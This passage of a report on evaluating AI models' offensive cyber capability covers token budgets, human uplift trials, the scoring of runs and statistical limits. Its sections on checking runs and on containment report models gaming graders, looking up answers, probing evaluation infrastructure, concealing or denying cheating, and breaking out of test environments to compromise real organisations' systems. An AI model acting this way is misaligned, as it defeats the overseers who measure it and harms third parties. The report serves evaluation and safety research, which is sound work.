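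The gains from smaller budgets up to that limit are much larger. AISI often summarises them as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes 80% of the time. The following figures come from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, and from AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier study of its ranges, together with a later AISI report on The Last Ones:

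| Measure | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of the leading models | About 2 hours (2.5 million tokens) | About 14 hours (50 million tokens) |
| Time horizon of one recent model | About 40 minutes (2.5 million tokens) | About 4 hours (50 million tokens) |
| Claude Opus 4.6's average progress on The Last Ones | 9.8 of 32 steps (10 million tokens) | 16 of 32 steps (100 million tokens) |

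The 14-hour figure is the least certain. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, the longest task in the set took an expert about 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is longer than any task the models attempted. In May, AISI considered time horizons impossible to calculate without a tight limit, because the best models solved nearly every task.

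### Why low budgets understate ability

A low token limit reduces scores most on long tasks. AISI compared the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task with the time an expert would need, and found that the tokens required grew in proportion to that time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes an expert ten times as long therefore requires roughly five to ten times as many tokens. If evaluators set one limit for all tasks, models get a full attempt at short tasks but run out of tokens on long ones. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a test limited to 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model. A limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on Zero Energy before they finished, because its median run used more tokens than that.

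Low token limits also hide differences between models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder CTF tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. Some of this improvement shows only when models have enough tokens to solve the harder tasks. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of the rate of progress was about 60% higher with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer that compares a new model with an older one under a low token limit may therefore conclude that little has changed even if the new model is considerably more dangerous.

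AISI says it could not separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model, and that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to measure success rates precisely. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

More tokens help on some tasks but not others. In *Beyond Success Rate*, agents solved more Cybench tasks when they could use more tokens, though some agents gained far more than others. On a test of investigating attacks, which is defensive work, extra tokens brought no meaningful improvement. AISI's explanation is that tokens are most useful when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If so, offensive tasks are among those where a small token budget most understates an agent's ability.

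A model's score also depends on how its token budget is divided between attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones on tests outside cybersecurity, keeping the total budget the same. Splitting the budget usually raised scores, but it helped newer models less and in a few cases lowered their scores. Turtayev's and Wei's teams got much better results from 2024 models by repeating attempts. With current models, evaluators may learn more by letting a single attempt run longer, at least on tasks that require many connected steps.

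### How large a budget is enough

Almost any attacker could give a model a larger token budget, since AISI notes that this requires no particular technical skill. It is also not very expensive. In AISI's study with Irregular, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive when evaluators run many tasks several times each.

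Evaluators need rapidly growing token budgets to keep finding further gains. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points for 25 times the budget. If the pattern continued, the next 25 points would require 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

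Irregular proposes choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If attempts cost $1 each and one in 50 succeeds, each success costs $50. If attempts cost $5 and one in five succeeds, the cost per success falls to $25. If they cost $20 and one in four succeeds, it rises to $80, because most of the extra money goes on attempts that would fail anyway. An attacker who watches costs would choose the budget with the lowest cost per success.

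That is useful for judging whether an attack would be profitable, but it is a poor stopping point for a test meant to rule out a danger. In the example, the $20 budget is wasteful but produces more successes per attempt. A state agency, or a criminal group expecting a large ransom, might be willing to pay $80. To assess the danger from such attackers, evaluators need to find the budget at which the success rate stops rising.

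AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but only to compare models over time. It acknowledges that this limit and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. The tight limit now only partly keeps the test from saturating. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in every attempt under the limit, and the sixth in every attempt without it. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt under the limit.

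To inform decisions about risk, AISI now tests leading models at several token budgets and reports how the results change. It is also trying to find the point beyond which a larger budget no longer lets a model solve harder tasks, and to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. Reliable predictions would be especially useful for screening, because a test that needs hundreds of millions of tokens per attempt is no longer cheap.

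## Testing the help a model gives to a person

A model that fails a task on its own may still help a person complete it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, gave 40 people eight hours each to attack a test network. All had experience in penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Half could use an agent, Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the rest had no AI. Everyone broke into the outer part of the network. Of the 20 people with the agent, 13 found weaknesses in the internal machines, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. The same agent working alone never got inside.

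Working alone, the agent spent its time on one web application, where it kept finding weaknesses that didn't get it in. One participant saw it stall on the same application and told it to try another. Of the 13 people who succeeded with AI, 12 got in through that other application. An autonomous test would have recorded only the failure. However, Yu and colleagues ran the agent alone just once. Even if it had the same 65% chance of getting in as an assisted person, a single run would fail about a third of the time.

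An autonomous test can also overstate what a novice would achieve. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 participants in a 24-hour university CTF competition with 17 new tasks. The participants had a chat assistant that used Claude models, and the researchers ran autonomous agents with the same models on the same tasks. The best agent would have come second, at a cost of about $95. Yet 85% of the participants with little experience of either AI or CTFs solved at most one task. Novices often pasted in a whole task with an instruction such as "solve this", and some kept asking for new answers in the hope that one would work.

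Part of this gap comes from the software, because the agents ran their own commands while the participants mostly copied commands from the chat and pasted back the output. A novice with an agent instead of a chat assistant might have done much better.

### How an uplift study works

An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend also testing the model alone, which shows whether the assisted participants contributed anything or just passed on its answers. The biology study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also includes unaided experts to show how close assisted novices come to expert performance.

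Researchers usually group participants by skill, then randomly choose who in each group gets the model. Everyone has the same time limit. Tasks with several stages are the most useful because they let researchers measure partial progress too.

Vaccaro and colleagues summarise the result as an uplift ratio, which is performance with the model divided by performance without it. A second measure, the synergy ratio, divides performance with the model by the better of the person alone and the model alone. The results of Yu and colleagues show how much both depend on the outcome chosen:

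| Outcome | People alone | Agent alone (one run) | People with the agent | Uplift ratio | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for weaknesses found | 26.75 | 76 | 65.95 | 2.5 | 0.87 |
| Share who found weaknesses in internal machines | 15% | 0% | 65% | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The agent scored higher alone than the average person did with its help, but it needed a person to gain access to internal machines. If the feared harm is a break-in, access is a better measure than the score.

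Ratios can also mislead when few people succeed, so readers need the success rates as well. A rise from 1% to 5% is a fivefold uplift, while a rise from 20% to 60% is only threefold but adds ten times as many successful attackers. If nobody succeeds without the model, a single success with it makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given people a new ability, but in a small study it could easily arise by chance.

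Detecting even a large effect takes many participants. If 10% of novices complete an attack with ordinary tools and 30% complete it with the model, a study would need about 62 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 100 in each group for a 95% chance, which Vaccaro and colleagues recommend because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm.

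### Early work at Meta and Amazon

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early cyber uplift study that Meta ran on its Llama 3 405B model. Meta recruited 62 of its employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff from other fields. Each had an hour to attack a practice system using a search engine but no AI, then an hour to attack a different system of similar difficulty with Llama's help.

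With Llama, the novices completed 22% more stages of the attack and saved about nine minutes per stage. The experts completed 6% fewer stages and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice completed a whole attack.

Because everyone worked without AI first, the novices may have improved through practice. Letting half the participants start with the model would have helped separate its effect from that of practice. Wan and colleagues also mention effects that could have hidden a benefit, such as sessions running into participants' meetings. Meta concluded that the uplift was negligible, but the study could detect only large effects. To support a claim of safety, researchers would have to show that any uplift is probably smaller than a limit they set in advance.

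Amazon's assessment of its Nova Premier model relied on experts and had no comparison group. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model knew more about security than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but solved no more of the 40 CTF tasks. Amazon's security staff then tried to use the model to develop malware that evades detection and to find critical flaws in old versions of open-source programs. They concluded that it stayed within Amazon's safety threshold.

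Krishna and colleagues do not report how many people took part or how much the model helped them, which makes the exercise closer to red-teaming, in which experts probe a system for dangerous behaviour, than to an uplift study. Amazon's threshold concerns help beyond what public tools provide, which only a comparison with those tools could measure.

The model's safeguards were also active. In one CTF task, a content filter stopped the model before it could produce the final exploit, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability. METR reviewed Amazon's separate tests of automated AI research and recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards off. The same advice would apply to the cyber tests.

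### Larger studies and newer models

AISI commissioned a larger trial from the research organisation RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 157 participants to work with or without AI. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three attacks, each a series of connected steps, and almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI.

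| Effect of AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the easiest attack | 18 percentage points higher | 5 percentage points higher |
| Speed of those who finished a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

The estimates for completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant, nor were the gains in speed. But the trial may have been too small to confirm an 18-percentage-point rise in completion, which would matter if it were real. If 10% of unaided novices had completed the easiest attack, RAND would have needed about 150 novices for an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, and the trial's 157 participants included people of all skill levels.

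AI helped the novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, so the trial measured the models' ability with safeguards in place, not their full ability.

Other studies also found that AI helped less skilled people more. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) observed 24 novices and 24 experts as they worked out, without the source code, what two programs did. AI roughly doubled the rate at which novices understood the software, bringing them to the experts' level, but barely helped the experts. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported on a competition with 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams. The assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times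 the human-only teams' overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the assisted teams may have been stronger to begin with.

The study by Yu and colleagues is an exception. Of its 40 participants, 26 had sustained or extensive experience, yet in 18 of 20 pairs the participant with an AI agent outscored the matched partner without one. Even so, the highest individual score came from someone working without AI. The agent could carry out long stretches of work, whereas participants in Meta's study had a chatbot.

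### Willingness and accuracy

Asking a model single questions costs much less than recruiting people. For *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 requests of the kind an attacker might send to a chatbot, such as a question about why a piece of code doesn't work. They based the requests on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of known attack techniques. They wrote each request in two versions, one stating the malicious purpose and one in neutral language.

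They measured how often each model answered, which they call compliance, and how often its answer to the neutral version was correct. They graded the answers automatically by checking for expected phrases or running the model's code in an isolated environment. For comparison, they also measured compliance with 40 openly malicious requests from HarmBench, an existing test.

| Model | Answered HarmBench requests | Answered with the purpose stated | Answered the neutral version | Correct on the neutral version |
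|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

A test of refusals alone would have made Gemini look the most dangerous, because it was the most willing to answer openly malicious requests. But it was also the least accurate, so its answers would have been the least useful. The table shows that refusals gave little protection against an attacker who phrased a request innocently. Many of these requests have legitimate uses, so refusing them all would have denied help to system administrators and security staff.

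The test does not show whether the answers would help someone complete an attack. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote detailed requests that named the relevant software, but a novice may not know what to ask. One beginner in the study by Tang and colleagues said this was their greatest limitation. The test also does not compare the model with a search engine, and its grader may mark an unexpected but valid answer as wrong. In a note on the project, *(Work in Progress) Building evaluations for cybersecurity assistance*, Lukošiūtė calls the test "tiny" and is unsure whether a high score is good or bad.

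### Why human studies may understate the help

Volunteers have less reason to persist than criminals. Yu and colleagues paid each participant about $150 regardless of the result. One participant stopped when the agent said it had run out of options. Another got a similar message but asked the agent to keep exploring, and eventually reached the internal machines. An attacker expecting a large ransom would probably behave more like the second participant.

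Short sessions also leave little time to learn how to use the model. Meta's participants had it for one hour, while real attackers can practise for months. In the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, people who knew little about security but had used AI for security tasks often did well, which suggests that such practice can partly replace security knowledge.

Studies with few participants can overstate or understate how much a model helps. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) mainly reports the performance of one novice, who was also the researcher. A single case like this can show that a result is possible, but not how common it is.

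The hardest problem to fix is that models change faster than researchers can complete a trial. In RAND's original trial, participants had up to eight hours and almost nobody completed the harder attacks. Four weeks after that trial, RAND published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the challenges with Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

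RAND also replaced chatbots with an agent, so better models alone do not explain the improvement. An agent might have beaten the trial's participants even with the 2025 models, as agents did in the competition. One model also had an easier task because it used progress that another had already made on a target. Even so, by the time the trial appeared, its reassuring results no longer described what a novice could do with publicly available AI.

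Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a new model's benchmark scores and data from earlier human studies to predict its uplift, then running a new trial only if the prediction is worrying. This would be much faster, but few cyber trials exist to base predictions on, and they differ in tasks, participants and software. A formula based on chatbot trials could badly underestimate how much an agent helps.

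### When an automated test can replace a human study

An automated test is a fair substitute for a test with novices when the model succeeds and a novice could have set it up. Sperisen and colleagues gave their agents simple instructions that required no real security knowledge, and intervened only to deal with stuck processes. They didn't test novices, but anyone able to install Claude Code could probably have done the same. The test must also use tools a novice could get and keep the safeguards a novice would face. AISI's results for the Astra models on Zero Energy don't qualify, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

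An automated test can also be enough for a model so weak that it fails easy tasks even with hints and a good scaffold. It is least reliable as a substitute for a trial with people when a model gets partway through an attack and stalls, because a skilled person might need to give the model only one instruction, as in the study by Yu and colleagues. Recording how much help such a model needs from a few experts costs less than a full trial, though it doesn't measure average uplift.

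Automated tests are also a poor substitute for tests with people when the attack depends on deceiving someone. Wan and colleagues at Meta tested Llama's phishing ability on victims played by another language model. Human graders largely agreed with the automated ratings of how persuasive the messages were, but the researchers acknowledge that simulated victims may not behave like real people.

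## Checking and scoring the runs

Each run of an automated test is scored as a success or a failure, and either score can be misleading. Before counting a run, evaluators have to check that the task could be solved, that the model really attempted it, that any solution used the skills the test was meant to measure, and that the test software worked.

| Fault | Effect on the score | Usual remedy |
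|---|---|---|
| The task has no solution | Too low for every model | Run a known solution in the same environment |
| The model refused or gave up | Too low | Count the refusals, then rerun with safeguards off or clearer instructions |
| The model used an unintended route | Too high if the run counts as a success, possibly too low if it counts as a failure | Close the loophole and rerun |
| The infrastructure failed | Usually too low | Discard the run and repeat it |

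Because a screening test clears the models that fail it, faults that lower scores are more dangerous than cheating, which usually raises them.

### Failures unrelated to ability

A task with no solution counts as a failure for every model. It doesn't change the models' ranking, but it lowers all their scores, which matters when a developer compares those scores with a fixed alarm level. Suppose four of 40 tasks have no solution and a model solves 16. Its score is 40%, just short of Shanghai AI Lab's alarm level for Cybench, but it solved 44% of the solvable tasks.

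Evaluators can catch most broken tasks by running a known solution, as Cybench did with its scripts. They can't do this for tasks such as Zero Energy, where nobody knows a solution in advance. Evaluators also need to check the instructions. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes runs in which a faulty prompt led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI is now adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

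Refusals are harder to spot, because a model that declines a task and a model that can't do it both end the run without a flag. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts (complete logs of what an agent wrote and did) from nine models that each attempted 71 CTF tasks ten times. One model did nothing but refuse in at least 30% of its attempts. It often typed its refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI could not tell whether the model could solve the tasks it had not tried.

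If a model refuses 30% of its runs and solves half of the rest, its score is 35% instead of 50%. Counting the best of ten runs on each task corrects this if the refusals are random, because the model will almost certainly attempt the task at least once. It doesn't help if the model refuses the same tasks every time.

Some models gave up partway through a task. They declared it impossible, asked an imaginary user for help, or wrote long summaries without running any more commands. In AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, about 30% of the messages from several agents said in effect that the task could not be solved. The newest model from each of the two developers rarely did this. Whether giving up counts as a lack of ability depends on whether the attacker is supervising the agent, since a person can tell it to continue, as one participant did in the study by Yu and colleagues.

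Infrastructure faults are usually the easiest to handle if evaluators decide beforehand which ones justify discarding a run. Otherwise, they may look harder for a reason to discard a run when its result surprises them. AISI was right to leave the interrupted run out of GPT-6 Astra's Zero Energy result, because the fault had nothing to do with the model. Counting it as a failure would have lowered the result from 11 of 11 to 11 of 12.

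### Successes by an unintended route

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of CAISI, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how evaluators have implemented it. CAISI searched its old transcripts for two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer during the test, for instance in an online write-up of the puzzle. Unlike contamination of the training data, this can happen even if the task is newer than the model. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended work.

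CAISI found successful solution contamination in 0.3% of its Cybench logs. Grader gaming was more common, at 4.8%, on its internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks models to exploit known flaws in server software. Some models took the server offline by a cruder method that did not use the specified flaw. That might satisfy a real attacker, but the test was meant to measure exploit development.

Attempts were much more common than successes. CAISI reports that every model in the Cybench logs tried to guess a flag at least once, and that no guess was right. Human reviewers confirmed the successful cases, but CAISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its search may have missed others.

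Later work suggests that cheating is now far more common. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a study by the security company Dreadnode of 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved 26.1% without cheating. So 15.4% of all runs passed by cheating, about 50 times CAISI's rate.

The instructions don't explain that gap, because CAISI had not told its models to avoid looking up Cybench answers either. Newer models are a likelier cause. In CAISI's logs, only o3 and GPT-5, two of the most capable models it had tested, solved a Cybench task by looking up the answer. The choice of tasks and the thoroughness of the review may also have contributed. Dreadnode checked every run, but each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, so each model's figures are based on 23 runs. That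 includes the most extreme case, in which cheating inflated a score fivefold.

The strictest instructions against cheating, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. The full version of *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that the instructions did not reduce the share of tasks solved honestly, so evaluators lose little by including them.

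Internet access makes cheating easier. In *CTFusion* (2026), an agent with web access solved 24.07% of the tasks in an older CTF set, compared with 12.59% for the original agent. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts, 63 of which involved copying the flag from an outside source. Some of the gain may still be real, because a web search can also find documentation that an attacker would use.

### AISI's findings on cheating

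In July 2026, AISI published rates for five models on its own cyber tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a run as cheating if the model took a shortcut that was outside the task's scope or against its rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures from AISI's chart:

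| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures count attempts to cheat, so they don't show how much cheating would have raised the scores. Differences between models with similar rates may also be due to chance. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 18%, and the rates of the other two OpenAI models fall within that range. AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating, and thinks the way a developer trains a model matters a good deal.

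The models searched for solutions online, attacked systems that weren't targets and probed the evaluation software for answers. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure from an outside service, which set off a security alert. Besides lowering a score, a broken task may therefore lead a persistent model to keep looking for other ways to finish it.

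AISI looked for cheating by having another language model read the full record of each run and label both the run and its individual actions. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by testing it on examples that people had already identified. AISI calls the cheating rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. If it caught 80% of attempts, for example, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 18%. The monitor may miss more than the test on known examples suggests, because those examples may leave out the kinds of cheating that are hardest to notice.

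AISI also reads transcripts manually before publishing capability results. It knows of no successful cheating by models in its reported results, though its reviewers could have missed a case.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a good substitute for these checks. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable evidence. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that Sol's reasoning showed no sign of unauthorised action in 40% of cases.

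### Reviewing runs and scoring the doubtful ones

A run can produce as much text as a novel, so people can't closely read every run of a large test. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends having language models flag suspicious runs and people check what they flag. CAISI found it best to start with models that flagged too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but will never see the cases the models miss. The models became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution and told them whether the run had succeeded. CAISI also combined the judgements of several models and used their disagreements to find unclear rules.

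Rules can be too strict or too loose. CAISI once forbade models to look up any further details of a flaw, even though a human researcher would normally download the program's source code and study it. The new rules allow models to download and study the source code but prohibit looking up existing exploits or detailed analyses of the flaw. Causing the right effect by another method now counts as a failure.

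Evaluators still have to decide how to score a run where the model cheated. Suppose that in ten runs a model succeeds honestly four times, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40% if the cheated runs count as failures, 57% if the evaluators discard them and 70% if they count as successes. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Discarding them overstates its ability if the model cheats mainly on tasks it would otherwise fail.

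The choice can overwhelm everything else in the result. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and estimated its time horizon, here the length of task that it completes half the time:

| Treatment of cheated runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

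METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models. When a test is meant to rule out a danger, it is safest to remove the shortcut and run the task again. If there is no time for that, a low score that depends on counting cheated runs as failures should not be enough to clear a model.

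### Containment and its cost

A model that looks for shortcuts outside its task may also act outside the test environment. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had broken out of their environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). In AISI's tests that month, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Irregular disclosed in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that models in a small fraction of its runs had attacked real systems, which they mistook for part of the exercise.

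According to OpenAI's (2026) account of both incidents, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, while Irregular's environment was online by mistake. After both incidents, evaluators had to stop testing and review old runs. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on July 23 and reviewed 141,006 runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found six in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems, all involving Irregular's environments. OpenAI paused some of its work and temporarily slowed testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

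Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have only a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, so spot checks of that size will probably miss problems this rare. Automatic monitoring is also difficult, according to Irregular, because every run of a cyber test looks like an attack and ordinary security tools flag the permitted actions too. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, which leaves little time to investigate alarms. The cost of a screening test therefore has to include containment and review as well as tokens, and for a cheap model, containment and review may cost more than the runs.

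Tighter containment also affects what the scores mean, since a real attacker would have internet access. As a compromise, CAISI lets models install software packages and visit a list of approved sites during its cyber tests. AISI now monitors evaluations as they run. If a monitor stops a run, evaluators should not record it as an ordinary failure, since the model might have gone on to find a permitted solution. Scores from before and after these changes may not be comparable.

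### One attempt or many

After deciding which runs count, evaluators can score them in two main ways. One is the success rate per attempt, which is the number of successful runs divided by the total number of runs. The other is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. On AISI's 71 tasks, the newest model from each developer had a pass@10 of 55%.

If a model has the same chance p of succeeding in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

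1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a success rate of 2%, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 87%.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

A screening test with ten runs would miss the model in the middle row 82% of the time, although an attacker who made 100 attempts with it would probably succeed.

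The formula applies to one task at a time. Using it with an average over many tasks can give a badly wrong answer, because models tend to solve some tasks repeatedly and others never. In the joint test by US AISI and UK AISI, o1 solved 35% of Cybench tasks per attempt. With a 35% chance on every task, it would have solved nearly 99% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solved 45%, so its chance of success on most of the unsolved tasks must have been very low.

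Attempts also may not be independent. A model may make the same mistake every time, which makes extra attempts less useful. In AISI's July incident, some agents found and used material that earlier agents had left online, so a later run could benefit from an earlier one.

### How much a few runs can show

Runs on cyber ranges are long, so evaluators often do only ten or so. Statisticians express the resulting uncertainty as a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true success rates that could plausibly have produced the observed result. These are the standard exact binomial intervals for some of AISI's published counts:

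| Result | Example | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones | 0% to 26% (one-sided) |
| 1 of 10 | Kimi K3 on The Last Ones | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview, earlier version, on The Last Ones | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | Mythos Preview, later version, on The Last Ones | 26% to 88% |
| 11 of 11 | GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | 72% to 100% |
| 12 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 74% to 100% |

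The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.37, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this large that often if the versions were equally good. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement. The results for the two Astra models don't show a difference in reliability either, although the newer one was much faster.

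Zero successes in ten runs is the result that matters most for ruling out a danger, and the only question is how high the true rate could be. That is why the table gives a one-sided limit. To find it, one looks for the success rate at which ten failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%

A model that completes a whole attack one time in four could therefore still fail all ten runs, though this would be somewhat unlikely. For more runs without a success, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Getting it below 2% takes 149 failures in a row. AISI estimated that one run of Opus 4.6 on a range costs $85, so 149 runs on a single range would cost about $12,700. A large developer could afford this, but it is far more than a quick screen should cost.

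Evaluators can save money by running some tasks more times than others. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which keeps testing where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. Evaluators need few runs of a task that a model always solves, but may want many runs of a dangerous task that it has never solved.

These intervals cover only chance variation between runs of the same task under the same conditions. They don't account for whether the range resembles a real network, whether a bigger token budget would have helped or whether the reviewers missed a refusal. Even if ten runs on one range give consistent results, they are weak evidence of how the model would do on another.

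### Time horizons

Success rates are hard to compare when tests contain tasks of different difficulty, which is one reason to use time horizons. To estimate a time horizon, evaluators typically fit a curve of a model's success rate against task length and find the length at which the rate falls to a chosen level, such as the 80% that AISI uses. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

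AISI uses these horizons mainly to track the rate of progress. In November 2025, it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which is about sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

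AISI recalculated the 4.7-month doubling time leaving out each model in turn and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the figure did not depend on any one model. The longest horizons are less certain. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and a few unusually easy or hard ones could shift those horizons considerably. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of all its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It had only a few timings for the longest six.

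When a model solves nearly every task, the curve stays above 80% across the range of the tasks, so the point where it would cross 80% is a guess based on extending the curve to longer tasks. AISI therefore reported very wide upper error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It calculated its error bars by repeatedly drawing random samples of both the tasks and the runs, which reflects the small number of long tasks better than treating every run as separate evidence.

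The research firm Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, independently found a similar trend, with a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The firm put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours. That figure is for a 50% success rate, so it is not comparable with AISI's horizons, which would be shorter for the same model and tasks.

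A model can sometimes complete tasks well beyond both its 80% and its 50% horizon. If it succeeds at such a task only 20% of the time, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of completing it at least once.

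## What a failure establishes

When a model fails a screening test, evaluators may conclude that it could not carry out the attack the test stands for. The reasoning has three steps:

1. A model able to carry out the real attack would pass this test, because the test is easier than the attack and the model gets help with it.
2. This model did not pass.
3. So it is not able to carry out the real attack.

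If statements 1 and 2 are true, statement 3 must be true too. Evaluators can confirm statement 2 by checking the runs. Statement 1 is an assumption that depends on five conditions:

- The attack requires the ability that the test measures.
- The test really is easier than the attack.
- The evaluators drew as much out of the model as an attacker would.
- The model tried to succeed.
- The evaluators ran the test often enough for a capable model to pass at least once.

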